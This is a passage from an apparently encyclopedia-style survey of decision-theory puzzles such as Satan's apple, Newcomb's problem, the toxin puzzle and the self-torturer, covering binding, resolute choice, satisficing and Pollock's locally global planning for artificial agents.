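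In a 2008 article, Arntzenius gave a different reply by describing a series of bets in which causal theorists do better. The Yankees have a 90 per cent chance of beating the Red Sox in each of ten games. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it.

A causal theorist ignores the prediction, because it has no effect on the game, and always bets on the Yankees. She can expect nine wins and one loss, for a gain of $7. An evidential theorist always bets on the Red Sox, because that bet pays more if she is going to win and costs less if she is going to lose. She can expect one win and nine losses, for a loss of $7. But if she could bind herself before hearing any predictions, she would commit to betting on the Yankees.

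The table gives typical winnings, assuming that the predictor filled the boxes before the agent was born.

| Case | Evidential theorist | Evidential theorist who can bind herself | Causal theorist | Causal theorist who can bind herself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Transparent boxes | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Ten baseball bets | −$7 | $7 | $7 | $7 |

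When agents can bind themselves, evidential theorists do at least as well as causal theorists in all three cases. This is awkward for Arntzenius and colleagues, who are causal theorists. They can use the Binding Principle to defend their verdict on the apple, but they would then lose two replies to their evidential opponents.

The principle would help causal theorists with another problem, which Gibbard and Harper called Death in Damascus. A man must go to Aleppo or Damascus, and Death is waiting in whichever city he was reliably predicted to choose. If he expects to go to Aleppo, he has reason to go to Damascus instead, and vice versa. In Reed Richter's version, the man starts halfway between the cities, an hour's walk from each, with five hours until nightfall, when jackals will eat him if he is still outside. Whenever he has walked far enough towards one city to expect to arrive there,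 he turns back. He wastes four hours this way that he would rather spend in either city. He could avoid this if he could bind himself to keep walking in one direction.

### The objection that binding changes the problem

Meacham rejects the Binding Principle. If Eve can bind herself, she has more options and therefore faces a different decision problem. Critics complain that standard theory leads her to disaster. Replying that she would have been safe if she could bind herself does not defend the theory, because her safety in a different situation does not make its advice any better in the one she is in.

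He compares this with some philosophers' defence of causal theory in Death in Damascus, which is that the man could let a coin decide where he goes. If Death cannot predict the coin, this raises the man's chance of surviving from almost none to one half. But a man with an unpredictable coin and the resolve to obey it faces a different problem, and a theory should also give good advice to a man without such a coin. Similarly, omniscience would be useful, but a theory's bad results for people who lack it still count against the theory.

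Meacham accepts a weaker principle, based on the idea that nobody is obliged to do what she cannot do. If no theory can avoid a bad result unless the agent can bind herself, then a particular theory is not at fault for failing to avoid it. This principle does not excuse standard theory, because some other theories keep Eve from disaster even when she cannot bind herself.

Meacham's objection to the Binding Principle is persuasive, but causal theorists have another defence of their verdict. In the no-influence case, taking a piece is better than refusing it, whatever Eve does with the other pieces. This argument does not depend on what would happen if she could bind herself. Meacham allows that standard theory might still be the best one overall, but he thinks its result in Satan's apple counts against it.

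### Choosing what one would have bound oneself to do

Meacham constructs a theory that does not require disaster even when the agent cannot bind herself. Under his "cohesive decision theory", she does what she would have bound herself to do if she had been able to. He ranks comprehensive strategies by their cohesive expected utility:

CoEU(CS) = Σᵢ ic(wᵢ : CS) × iu(wᵢ)

Here CS is the proposition that the agent follows a particular strategy, and w₁, w₂ and so on are the possible outcomes. The utility she initially gives wᵢ is iu(wᵢ), and ic(wᵢ : CS) is her initial degree of belief in wᵢ on the supposition that she follows the strategy. Evidential theorists can interpret this as a conditional probability, and causal theorists as the probability that following the strategy would bring wᵢ about. The agent should always choose an act that belongs to a strategy with the highest cohesive expected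 utility.

Eve therefore compares whole strategies from the start, and taking every piece is far worse than taking only the first few. When she reaches piece 1,000,001, she no longer decides whether to take it by holding her other choices fixed.

Since no strategy is best, Meacham assumes that she may choose any that comes within a very small margin of the least upper bound. If the margin is 0.001, taking only the first nine pieces is not enough, because it falls short of 1 by about 0.002. Taking the first ten falls short by slightly less than 0.001, so she may stop after piece 10 or any later piece.

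Meacham's theory does not require Eve to stop at any particular piece. Whichever piece Satan is offering, some good enough strategy includes taking it and stopping later. Eve could therefore take every piece and lose Eden without making a choice that the theory forbids. Meacham acknowledges that his theory only permits her to stop. Theories like those of Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen can require her to stop if she has already planned to.

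An obvious objection to cohesive decision theory is that people should act on their current beliefs, not the ones they started with. Meacham replies that a comprehensive strategy already takes new information into account, because it specifies what to do under every set of beliefs the agent might come to have. For example, Eve's strategy might be to stop at twenty pieces, or at five if she learns that Satan has lied and the penalty applies to anyone who takes six.

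This leaves the question of which beliefs count as initial. It would be arbitrary to use the first beliefs a person happened to have. Meacham prefers the beliefs a person ought to have if she had no evidence. Philosophers disagree about whether these would be the same for everyone.

The theory's recommendations are also bad for people who are unlikely to follow their best strategy. In another of Meacham's examples, an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of a bar but expects to start drinking if she goes there. Suppose an evening there without drinking is worth 5 to her, staying at home is worth 0, and drinking is worth −100. If she thinks she would drink with probability 0.9, the expected value of going is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × (−100) = −89.5, so under standard theory she should stay at home. Under cohesive theory she should go, because her best strategy is to go and not drink, which is worth 5. Meacham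 counts this as a drawback of his theory, along with the result that its evidential version favours taking only one of the transparent boxes.

The same defect could matter to Eve when her choices do influence one another. If she knew that taking piece 1 would give her an irresistible craving for the rest, she should refuse it. Under cohesive theory, however, she should still take it, because her best strategies all involve taking it and stopping later.

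### Refusing as evidence that others refuse

Evidential decision theorists may be able to save Eve without binding or a new theory. Arntzenius and colleagues point out that, in the advisors case, an evidential theorist counts advisor 37's refusal as evidence that similar advisors will refuse too, and therefore as a reason for advisor 37 to refuse.

Very weak evidence may be enough to justify refusing a piece. With Meacham's numbers, piece 37 is worth less than a hundred-billionth of a unit, and losing Eden means losing 10 units. If we ignore what an advisor's choice indicates about how much of the rest of the apple Eve will eat, advisor 37 should refuse if taking the piece would raise his probability that she will lose Eden by even one in a trillion. Advisor 1, who decides about half the apple, should refuse only if taking it would raise his probability by more than 5 percentage points.

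Suppose every advisor thinks that taking his piece would raise the probability of Eve losing Eden by 0.1 percentage points, an expected loss of 0.01. Only the first six pieces are each worth more than this, so the first six advisors take theirs and the rest refuse. Eve keeps Eden and eats 63/64 of the apple.

This good result is fragile, however. If advisor 7 works out what all the others will do, his own choice no longer gives him evidence about them. He can then see that taking piece 7 would gain Eve a little more apple at no risk, and every later advisor who works out what the others will do can see the same about his own piece.

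Dreier's point creates a further difficulty for the evidential reply. If each advisor has even a tiny independent chance of taking his piece by mistake, infinitely many of them will take theirs with probability 1. Advisor 37's refusal is then no evidence that Eve will keep Eden, because he is already certain that she will lose it. The reply therefore works only if the advisors are almost perfectly reliable as well as alike.

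Arntzenius and colleagues reject the reply. When advisor 37 refuses his piece, he becomes more confident that the others will refuse theirs, but he doesn't cause them to refuse. His refusal gives him good news about Eve but leaves her worse off.

An evidential theorist can answer that a group of evidential advisors may keep Eve in Eden, while a group of causal theorists will not. Evidential theorists argue the same way about Newcomb's problem, and causal theorists will again reply that each advisor has to take the others' choices as given.

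Meacham mentions in a footnote a version of his theory that would let the advisors coordinate without relying on such evidence. It ranks combinations of strategies, one for every possible agent, and each agent does his part in the best combination. In the advisors case no combination is best, but if good enough combinations are acceptable, the advisors after the first ten may all refuse. They could still fail to coordinate, because the ranking does not determine which good enough combination to follow.

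The evidential reply does not help Eve either if she makes all the choices herself and treats them as independent. In Meacham's version of the apple she does both, so she takes every piece and loses Eden even if she follows evidential decision theory.

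## Keeping to a plan without being bound

An agent who cannot bind herself can still make a plan. Eve can decide before the first piece to take a million pieces and then stop, and the wine owner can decide to drink in year 100. But each stays free to change her mind, and when the time comes to stop, she could still do better by taking one more step. For this reason, Arntzenius and colleagues think such a plan does not help Eve in the no-influence case.

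A plan might still make Eve more likely to stop, as a weak form of binding would. Edward McClennen, David Gauthier and Michael Bratman make the bolder claim that adopting a plan can change what it is rational to do later even if it changes none of the payoffs (*Dynamic Choice*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007).

### Resolute choice

An agent whom decision theorists call sophisticated predicts her own choices and rules out any plan she expects to abandon. McClennen's resolute agent first compares whole plans and chooses one, then follows it at each step because she has adopted it. If she planned to drink the wine in year 100, she drinks it then, without comparing drinking with waiting as if she had just found the bottle.

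McClennen defends this by comparing ways of deliberating. He thinks a rational agent follows whichever procedure best serves her concerns, and that choosing the best act at each step is not always that procedure. An owner who compares each year only with the next gets 0, while one who plans to drink in year 100 and keeps to her plan gets 0.99. Eve gets −9 if she judges every piece separately and almost 1 if she resolutely stops at a million pieces.

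A critic can accept these figures and still deny that Eve has a reason to refuse the next piece. The figures show that being resolute is beneficial, but being superstitious or forgetful might be beneficial too.

### Constrained maximization

Gauthier answers this critic with his constrained maximizer, who pursues her aims as well as she can within the commitments she has made. In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) defends the idea with a story adapted from Hume. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later, and both would do better by harvesting together. The neighbour will help only if she expects help in return. But the farmer is about to retire to Florida, so he will gain nothing by helping her once his own crops are in. She knows this, so each harvests alone.

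Gauthier thinks the farmer has misunderstood his own reasons and should compare whole courses of action, considering only those he can choose. He cannot choose both to give a sincere assurance and to break it, because giving it sincerely involves intending to keep it. The best course he can choose is therefore to give the assurance and return the help, and his reason for choosing it still holds when his neighbour's crops are ready. Gauthier finds it troubling to suppose otherwise, because if a person's reasons come from the aim that her life go well, acting on them successfully should not make it go worse.

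Eve likewise cannot sincerely plan to stop at a million pieces and also choose, at the outset, to take the next one. But unlike the farmer, she has no best course of action. If her reason to refuse a piece must come from the best course she could have chosen, she has no reason to refuse.

Gauthier also gives a condition that does not require a best course of action. Mintoff (2022), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*, quotes him as saying that it is rational to keep a commitment if one expects one's life to go better by keeping it than if one had made no commitment. Suppose that without a plan the wine owner would wait for ever and Eve would take every piece. Drinking in year 100 then meets the condition, because it is worth 0.99 rather than 0, and so does stopping at a million pieces, which is worth almost 1 rather than −9. However, a commitment to drink in year two, which is worth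 0.5, or to take no apple, which is worth 0, also meets it. The condition therefore gives Eve a reason to keep almost any plan that saves her from ruin, including some very poor ones.

### Bratman's norms against reconsidering

In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman (2009) starts from how people ordinarily use plans. They settle partial plans in advance, fill in the details as time passes, and carry them out. This lets them organise their lives and coordinate with others, which they could hardly do if they reopened every question whenever it came up. Bratman therefore holds that there is rational pressure to keep a plan as long as nothing is wrong with it. He also thinks a planner should consider how she will see matters when the plan is complete, or at suitable stages along the way. Other things being equal, she should not change the plan in ways she will regret.

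Warren Quinn's "self-torturer", from 1993, illustrates this no-regret condition. A man wears a device that passes a current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may move up one setting for $10,000, but he can never permanently go back. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, yet the highest ones are excruciating. So he always prefers to move up by one, but he would much rather stay at 0 than end at 1,000. Suppose he has planned to stop at 20. If he abandons the plan merely because he now prefers 21, he will keep moving up for the same reason until he reaches 1,000, and he will regret it. Bratman concludes that the man should keep to his plan.

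In the no-influence case, the condition helps Eve only if she treats taking piece 1,000,001 as part of a pattern. The condition seems to suit her because she will have time to regret losing Eden once Satan has offered her every piece. But she will have nothing to regret about that one piece, since she took infinitely many others and refusing it would have left her outside Eden with slightly less apple. She can, however, regret her general readiness to revise the plan.

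It helps the wine owner even less. In year 1,000 she can drink a wine worth 0.999, which is better than the one she passed up in year 100, so she has no reason to regret waiting. The same is true in every later year. She would regret waiting only if she came to believe that she would never drink, and because there is no final year, she never has to accept that.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman has since distanced himself from the idea that a planner should act against her present preferences. In work from 2014 and 2018, he suggests that she may instead be under rational pressure to change them. Eve would then come to prefer refusing piece 1,000,001. But she would have to stop wanting that piece because of a number she had picked earlier.

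### Kavka's toxin puzzle

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) tests how far a plan can justify an act. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The money would reach her account in the morning, and she would not have to drink the toxin to keep it. Kavka rules out tricks such as hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention.

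Suppose she values the money at 100 and the illness at −10. If she forms the intention and drinks, she ends up with 90, and if she does neither, she gets 0. But by the afternoon, drinking can only leave her 10 worse off. If she foresees that she will therefore not drink, she cannot intend to, and she does not get the money.

Gauthier and McClennen hold that if she did well to adopt the plan, it is rational for her to drink. Many philosophers find this unbelievable. In *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, Levy rejects two arguments that a rational intention makes the intended act rational: one that treats the intention as a promise to oneself, and Gauthier's argument from self-interest. Part of the difficulty is that, as Fumagalli observes, the payoff for forming an intention can be at least partly independent of the payoff for acting on it.

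Someone who would refuse to drink the toxin can still think that Eve should keep to her plan. Eve benefits from carrying out the whole plan, not from merely intending to, because she keeps Eden only if she actually refuses all but finitely many pieces. Bratman's no-regret condition reflects this difference between the cases, since a person who drank the toxin would afterwards wish she had poured it away.

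Each of Eve's refusals, however, looks rather like drinking the toxin. Refusing piece 1,000,001 deprives her of a little apple and does not affect whether she stays in Eden. The wine owner's plan is easier to defend, because drinking in year 100 gets her the wine. She gives up at most about 0.0001 by not waiting until year 101.

### Why year 100?

Deferral problems raise a difficulty for all three accounts that the toxin and the harvest do not. The farmer can defend his plan as the best one he could have chosen, but a wine owner who plans to drink in year 100 cannot, because a plan to drink in year 101 was better and was available from the start. If she switches to that plan in year 100, she can say that she is still a resolute planner and has merely corrected a mistake, and she can say the same in year 101 if she defers again.

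She might reply that she is defending a policy of not revising, not year 100 in particular. Bratman discusses this kind of defence as "two-tier consequentialism", in which a person judges general policies about keeping intentions by their results, and particular acts by whether they fit the policy. J. J. C. Smart called a similar approach to morality "rule-worship", because it requires people to follow a rule even when they can see that breaking it would be better. Bratman accepts only a restricted version of the two-tier view, meant to avoid a similar charge, and attributes an unrestricted one to McClennen.

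The wine owner has no best policy either. Suppose she first plans to drink the wine in year 100, and each revision adds one year.

| Policy | Year of drinking | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Never revise | 100 | 0.99 |
| Revise once | 101 | 0.9901 |
| Revise 900 times | 1,000 | 0.999 |
| Revise whenever a later year is better | Never | 0 |

These figures give her an excellent reason to reject the last policy, but no reason to prefer never revising to revising just once, since revising once is slightly better. If she allows herself one revision, the same comparison will favour another in year 101.

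A better defence is that she has learned nothing new since she chose year 100. She already knew then that the wine would be better in year 101, and by how much. Gauthier says that a change of mind can be reasonable if, for example, someone discovers that the situation was not as they supposed, finds that it has turned out significantly differently from what they expected, or comes to have different values. None of these has happened to her. She can justify choosing year 100 only by saying that she had to choose some year, but she can justify not waiting now by saying that she already took the extra year into account.

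This gives her a consistent reason to drink, but only if a settled question should stay settled until something changes. Arntzenius and colleagues would not accept that, since they think each choice depends on the expected utilities at the time. Bratman's rule that one should keep a plan while nothing is wrong with it does not resolve the dispute. If being worse than another available plan counts as something wrong, every plan for the wine has something wrong with it from the start, because another plan is always better.

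### Stopping without having planned to

The owner may not need to defend any particular year if she can stop without a plan. Tenenbaum and Raffman propose this kind of solution for the self-torturer. They consider "vague projects", which are not completed at any definite moment. Someone writing a memo can surf the web for one more second without endangering it, but she will miss her deadline if she does this for long enough. She doesn't need to decide in advance when to stop surfing. She is permitted to work on the memo even when surfing would be better at that moment, and she must do so often enough to finish it.

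The wine owner needs to use such a permission only once, in any year she likes, but Eve could use it infinitely often, by refusing every second piece, and still lose Eden.

Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, also separates what is optimal from what one ought to do, arguing that even if moving up a setting would always best satisfy the man's preferences, it does not follow that he ought always to move up. Chrisoula Andreou, in a 2023 book whose view she explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that rationality depends on a person's appraisals of outcomes as acceptable or unacceptable, as well as on their preferences. Eve could then treat losing Eden as unacceptable without thinking that one stopping place is best. Andreou's encyclopedia entry, revised in 2025, still calls it "a big if" whether Bratman, Gauthier or McClennen is on the right track.

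If Eve is permitted to refuse each piece but never required to, then no single choice is a mistake even if she takes them all, so any fault must lie in the series of choices as a whole.

### Hedden's case against norms for whole series

Arntzenius and colleagues reject this diagnosis because they think a standard for a whole series could not motivate anyone. Brian Hedden gives a more detailed argument in "Options and Diachronic Tragedy" (2015). He calls a series of acts tragic if the agent prefers some other possible series throughout. In one of his examples, adapted from Derek Parfit, a young Russian nobleman is a fervent leftist who knows he will be a fervent rightist by 60. He arranges to give $50,000 to left-wing causes, and at 60 he gives $50,000 to right-wing ones. The donations cancel out, and at both ages he would prefer to make neither.

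It is tempting to conclude that preferences leading to such a series must be irrational. Whatever the nobleman does, he seems to do something he ought not to do, either at one of the two moments or over the whole period. Hedden replies that "ought" does not apply to whole series:

1. What a person rationally ought to do must be something she can do and believes she can do. It must also depend only on her beliefs and desires. Suppose two hikers with the same beliefs and desires reach a swollen creek, and only one of them could in fact get across. It would be odd if rationality required one to cross and the other to go home.
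2. Only the decisions that she can make at that moment meet these conditions.
3. A series of acts spread over time is not such a decision, although a decision to carry out the series may be.
4. So it is a mistake to say that she ought, or ought not, to perform the series.

Whether Eve is irrational depends on what she believes about her own decisions. If she thinks she would carry out a decision to stop at a million pieces, she ought to make that decision or a similar one, and it would be irrational just to take piece 1 and leave the rest open. If she thinks that deciding now would make no difference later, she can take every piece without deciding irrationally. The same is true if she sincerely decides to stop, wrongly expects to carry this out, and later reopens the question.

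Hedden compares the agent at different times to the players in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by defecting but both would do better if neither did. Philosophers do not usually infer that the pair is irrational, and Hedden thinks that the preferences in Satan's apple are probably rational too. He also allows that, if weakness of will is a failure of rationality, someone may be irrational because she cannot control her later selves through her present decisions. Arntzenius and colleagues deny that lacking the power to bind oneself makes a person irrational.

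Hedden's argument depends mostly on its second step. Gauthier thinks that people choose whole courses of action and that the choice continues to give them reasons. Hedden thinks that Eve's original decision matters at piece 1,000,001 only if it has affected what she then believes or wants. A reader who thinks that someone can be irrational for never practising the piano, even though no single day's practice was essential, will probably reject Hedden's account of what can be irrational.

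### Does the apple count against causal decision theory?

Even if a series of choices can be irrational, Eve's ruin may not count against the theory that leads her to it. In *Bad Apples and Broken Ladders*, Bales defends causal decision theory against pragmatic arguments, which criticise a theory because its followers suffer a loss. He thinks such an argument succeeds only if the agent could foresee and avoid the loss and gets nothing that makes up for it.

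A pragmatic argument must also explain why such a loss is a sign of irrationality. The natural explanation is that the agent could have followed a series of acts she prefers. But in Satan's apple, whichever series Eve follows, she could have followed another that she prefers, so causal theory's leading her to such a series is no special objection to the theory.

A critic could count only losses that leave the agent worse off than when she started. Bales replies that this reflects a common human bias towards giving the starting point more importance than it deserves. The critic could instead object only to large avoidable losses. Eve can improve on taking twenty pieces by less than a millionth, but she can improve on taking every piece by more than nine. This approach would work for the apple and the bounded wine, but not for the unbounded wine, because whatever year the owner chooses, she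 could have gained a million more by waiting.

Bales also answers an argument of Martin Peterson's that is closer to the wine problem. In it, Jacob is offered bet after bet until he refuses one, and if he never refuses, he loses his stake with probability 1. Bales points out that causal theory does not tell Jacob to take the current bet if he is certain he would take every later one, and that if he is not certain, he cannot foresee the loss. A wine owner who keeps waiting because she expects to drink later is in the same position as an uncertain Jacob. Eve's position is different, because in the no-influence case she should take the next piece even if she is certain that she will take them all.

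Bales does accept some standards for whole sequences of acts. Bales and Benn argue that we have to accept moral norms for sequences as well as for individual acts to make sense of acts beyond the call of duty.

### What an intention can do for Fred

Fred, who wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often, shows how much an intention can achieve without binding anyone. Suppose his intention is so weak that he has only a one in a thousand chance of acting on it each time, independently of the other times. He will still say "1" infinitely often with probability 1. Jamie Dreier's calculation about Eve uses the same reasoning, except that the small independent chances make her lose Eden. Fred would win even by tossing a coin each time. Since he is always indifferent between his two answers, the mild pressure Bratman describes would be enough to keep him to his plan.

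If Fred forms the intention but by extraordinary bad luck says "0" every time, Arntzenius and colleagues think he has made no irrational decision. They acknowledge that philosophers who apply standards of rationality to whole series of decisions may disagree, and cite Robert Stalnaker's analysis of a game in which a player forgets earlier moves. On that view, Fred's series of answers may be irrational even though each "0" was as good as a "1" would have been.

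## Stopping at good enough

A wine owner who drinks in year 100 cannot claim to have chosen the best year, because no year is best. She might say instead that the wine was good enough. This would be satisficing, which means choosing an option because it meets a set standard instead of looking for the best. Herbert Simon proposed satisficing in 1955 for agents who lack the means to search for the best option, but in the wine owner's case no best option exists.

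### When something better is free

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), who credit Simon with emphasising the problem, point out that real agents take time to work out which act is best. The longer they take, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine their assumptions. Agents may do better to take the first acceptable option.

Stopping early for this reason can itself be a way of maximising. Suppose a shopper has found a pair of shoes, and visiting another shop would lower her utility by 3 units but give her a one in five chance of finding a pair worth 10 more. The expected value of the visit is 0.2 × 10 − 3 = −1, so she should buy the shoes she has found. She stops because further search isn't worthwhile, which could be true even if the shoes were poor, whereas a satisficer would consider only whether the shoes were good enough.

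The wine owner already knows what the wine will be worth in every year and loses nothing by waiting, so she needs a bolder kind of satisficing, which Michael Slote defends in *Beyond Optimizing* (1989). In one of his examples, someone who has had a good lunch would enjoy a free snack from the refrigerator beside his desk, but goes without because he is content as he is. Slote thinks this can be rational, even though the snack would make the man slightly better off. Tenenbaum, in *Acting and satisficing*, imagines buying shoes at the second shop he visits. A friend tells him that Toronto has dozens more shoe shops, that he would very probably find a nicer and cheaper pair, and that he still has time to return the ones he bought. He replies that his shoes are good enough.

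Rubio (2017), in *God Meets Satan's Apple*, calls people extreme satisficers if they settle for good enough even when a best option is available, and moderate satisficers if they do so only when no best option exists. Slote's office worker is an extreme satisficer, because he declines the snack even though taking it would be best.

When God offers any finite lifespan and the value of a lifespan has no upper bound, Arntzenius and colleagues only rank the options and set no such standard. A similar ranking for the wine would be accurate, but the owner could not use it to decide when to drink. It would also give no reason to call an owner who never drinks irrational rather than worse off than most.

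### Meacham's margin

Meacham prefers satisficing to a bare ranking because he wants to be able to say what an agent ought to do. His working rule has three parts, which depend on a large number n:

- If some act has the highest expected utility, the agent must choose such an act.
- If no act does, but the expected utilities have a least upper bound, she may choose any act within 1/10ⁿ of it.
- If they have no upper bound, she may choose any act with an expected utility of at least 10ⁿ.

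Suppose the owner is filling in the merchant's form and n is 2. The margin for the bounded wine is then 0.01. In year 100 the wine falls short of the bound by 0.01, so she may write "100" or any later year. The unbounded wine must be worth at least 100 units, which allows the same years. If n is 6, the earliest year she may write is one million for either wine.

Although the dates match, the owner can say how much she might be giving up only with the bounded wine, where the margin limits her loss to 1 per cent of the distance between never drinking and the bound. With the unbounded wine, she cannot say what share of the possible value she has secured, and even the figure of 100 depends on our choice of unit. If one unit were ten years' improvement instead of one year's, a minimum of 100 units would require her to wait until year 1,000. Any minimum ensures that she eventually drinks, but she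 has no better reason to choose 100 than 100,000.

A fixed minimum can also be useless when it is out of reach. In Rubio's example, someone whose standard is $77 receives a blank cheque on an account containing exactly $77. The bank handles fractions of a cent, however small, and rejects any cheque that would empty the account, so she can write any amount below $77 but not $77 itself. No amount she can write is good enough and none is best, so neither satisficing nor maximising helps her. Meacham's margin does help, because it lets her take $76.99.

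However, his rule works only for choosing a plan. If an owner with the bottle at home reaches year 100 and is sure that she would drink next year, waiting is the best act, so the first part of the rule requires it. The rule also requires Eve to take every piece in the no-influence case. A moderate satisficer can choose a good plan when no plan is best, but only an extreme satisficer can decline a slightly better act while carrying it out.

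### Applying the standard again each year

An extreme satisficer still needs a standard that she will eventually meet. Suppose the owner applies one of three rules afresh each year.

| Rule | Bounded wine | Unbounded wine |
|---|---|---|
| Drink once the wine is worth a fixed amount (0.99 if bounded, 100 if unbounded) | Year 100 | Year 100 |
| Drink once no later year would be at least 1 per cent better | Year 101 | Never |
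| Drink only a wine that is a little better than this year's | Never | Never |

The wine eventually reaches the fixed standard because it improves while the standard stays the same. The second rule works for the bounded wine because its value never reaches 1. In year 101 the wine is worth 100/101, and a wine 1 per cent better would be worth exactly 1, so the owner stops waiting and drinks. The unbounded wine can always improve by another 1 per cent, so under this rule its owner never drinks. If "good enough" means a little better than the wine is now, the owner always waits for next year, because today's wine can't meet that standard.

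Even the fixed standard must require her to drink as soon as she can meet it. If it only permits her to drink any wine worth at least 0.99, then in year 100 she may also wait for year 101, when the wine will still meet the standard, and she could keep waiting for ever without breaking the rule.

A standard that rises with experience can be useful in other problems. In *Case Based Optimization*, Gilboa and Schmeidler study an agent who adjusts her aspiration level, the result she regards as satisfactory. The adjustments must be realistic, moving the level closer to the best average result so far, and ambitious, for example by starting high or by pushing the level up over time. They show that such adjustments guarantee that she chooses optimally when she faces the same choice repeatedly. She gets a result each time, so a high aspiration level makes her try other options, and a realistic one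 lets her return to the best of them. The wine owner gets a result only once, when she drinks the wine, and she never drinks it if she raises her standard whenever the wine is about to meet it.

### Why Pollock gave up on the best plan

Pollock returned to the problem of missing optima while designing artificial agents. His OSCAR project aimed to build an agent that could reason about its surroundings, and he often used the example of a rover exploring an unknown planet. *Against Optimality* argues that such an agent should choose plans rather than single acts, but that it cannot choose them by looking for the best one.

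He begins with acts that belong together. An agent must move a ton of gold and a ton of silver with a truck that can carry both at once, but doing so might damage its springs. If we compare single trips, carrying both metals may be the best, because it achieves both goals. But if there is time, the agent should make two trips, even though neither trip on its own would be better than carrying both metals at once.

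Comparing plans raises a new difficulty, because an agent can always extend them. Suppose an office robot can deliver a document to office A, which is worth 10, or to office B, which is worth 8. Delivering to A seems better, but delivering to B and then recharging the battery, which is worth another 5, comes to 13. Delivering to A and then recharging comes to 15, and the robot could add another errand to either plan. If a plan is acceptable only when no competing plan is worth more, the robot can hardly ever accept one.

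The robot could avoid this by comparing only "universal plans", which cover everything it will do for the rest of its existence. Pollock thinks this is hopeless. An agent that distinguished situations by just 300 yes-or-no properties would have to plan for 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) situations, more than the number of elementary particles in the universe, which is 10⁷⁸ by one estimate. Pollock (2000), in *Locally Global Planning*, adds that plans on this scale need a horizon, a time beyond which the agent does not plan, and that any choice of horizon is arbitrary. The agent might survive beyond it, and what happens then could matter enough to reverse the comparison.

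Pollock accepts that small problems have best plans. In one of his examples, an agent has 300 chances to press buttons, each of which makes a robot arm try to remove a different one of 300 blocks from a table. A press costs $2, and a removed block earns $100. The arm always succeeds with a clean block but only one time in ten with a greasy one, and each block has an even chance of being greasy. The first press of a button is worth 0.55 × $100 − $2 = $53. A second press of the same button, without first paying to look at the table, is worth only 0.045 × $100 − $2 = $2.50. The best plan is therefore to press each button once, and everyone Pollock asked found it quickly, without planning for every situation that other plans might have led to.

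### Locally global planning

Pollock's alternative is "locally global planning". The agent makes small plans for particular goals and combines those it has adopted but not yet carried out into a master plan. It judges any change to the master plan by its marginal expected value:

MEV(C, M) = EV(M Δ C) − EV(M)

It is rational to make a change C to the present master plan M if and only if EV(M Δ C) − EV(M) is positive, where EV is expected value and M Δ C is the master plan after the change. A change may add some plans and delete others. For example, if a truck is due to refuel at one station and a cheaper one is found, the change should delete the first plan as well as add the second, since merely adding the second would send the truck to both stations.

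Pollock's agent starts with an empty master plan and keeps looking for improvements. When it has to act, it follows the best plan it has found so far. Pollock distinguishes this from satisficing. A satisficer rejects any plan below her threshold and is content with the first one that reaches it. Pollock's agent provisionally accepts any plan that is better than doing nothing, and replaces it whenever it finds a better one.

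We can apply this procedure to Pollock's own bottle. An owner with an empty master plan never drinks the wine. Adding "drink in year two" raises the plan's value from 0 to 0.5, so she adds it. Changing the year to three raises the value to 0.667, and changing it to four raises it to 0.75. Each change meets Pollock's condition, and she can always make another because a later year always raises the value.

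Endless revision need not be a fault. In *Plans And Decisions* (2005), Pollock describes decision-making as a process that does not terminate and has no precise target. A rover can keep improving its plans for as long as it exists and still accomplish a great deal, because events force it to act on the plans it has. If a sandstorm is coming, it must take shelter before it has compared every possible refuge. Nothing forces the wine owner to act, and each time the year in her plan arrives, she has had ample time to notice that the next would be better. So she never drinks the wine, even though the value of her master plan approaches 1.

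She would drink if she did not consider the change. Pollock acknowledges that a complete theory must explain how an agent selects changes to consider, and notes that new observations often prompt new planning, as when a rover discovers a chasm in its path. An owner who reconsidered only after such a discovery would drink in year 100, because she never learns anything unexpected about the wine. She would then resemble Bratman's planner, who keeps a plan while nothing is wrong with it. But by Pollock's principle, it is rational to adopt any change that raises the value of the master plan, and she can think of waiting another year without a discovery to prompt her.

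Pollock developed the theory further in *Thinking about Acting* (2006). In a review of the book, Morton interprets its outline plan for a whole life differently. He takes the agent to keep this plan as long as it can expect good enough results, which he calls "something vaguely like satisficing". If the wine owner treated her plan this way, she would drink in year 100. But Morton complains that Pollock does not justify his balance between calculating small plans carefully and treating the large one more loosely. He also warns that a combination of maximally efficient procedures may not be maximally efficient. Endlessly revising the plan for the wine is an extreme example of this.

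### Is it irrational to take less knowingly?

An owner who drinks the wine in year 100 knows that it would be better a year later and that she would lose nothing by waiting. Choosing an option while believing that a better one is available seems clearly irrational.

Her critic can ask what her standard of 0.99 represents. If she does not care about improvements beyond 0.99, we described her preferences wrongly, and there is no puzzle because year 100 is as good as any later year. If she does care about them, she has a reason to wait, and calling the wine good enough does not remove that reason. Slote's example suggests an answer. The office worker would enjoy the snack, so he has some reason to take it, but he does not seem irrational if he doesn't bother. Likewise, the owner can admit that the wine would be better next year but deny that she must therefore wait.

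This answer is most convincing when the sacrifice is small, as it is with the bounded wine. It also requires her to say what has to be good enough. Rubio objects that if the standard applies to the state of the whole world, someone in a sufficiently good world could behave as badly as she liked without bringing the world below it.

Another reply applies whatever the size of the sacrifice. If a person ought to do only what she can do, she cannot be required to choose the best year when no year is best. Pollock similarly argues that a correct theory of rationality cannot require the impossible, and that an agent must still be allowed to adopt some plan when no plan is optimal.

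This is a good defence of what the owner writes on the merchant's form, but it is weaker when she has the bottle at home. The critic then asks only that she choose the better of two acts in year 100, which she can do. Her best reply is that he will make the same demand every year.

### A perfectly rational chooser

Rubio tests the demand for the best on a chooser who cannot be irrational. Suppose that God must decide which world to create and that for every possible world there is a better one. In one version of his argument, Rubio relies on two principles that he considers weak:

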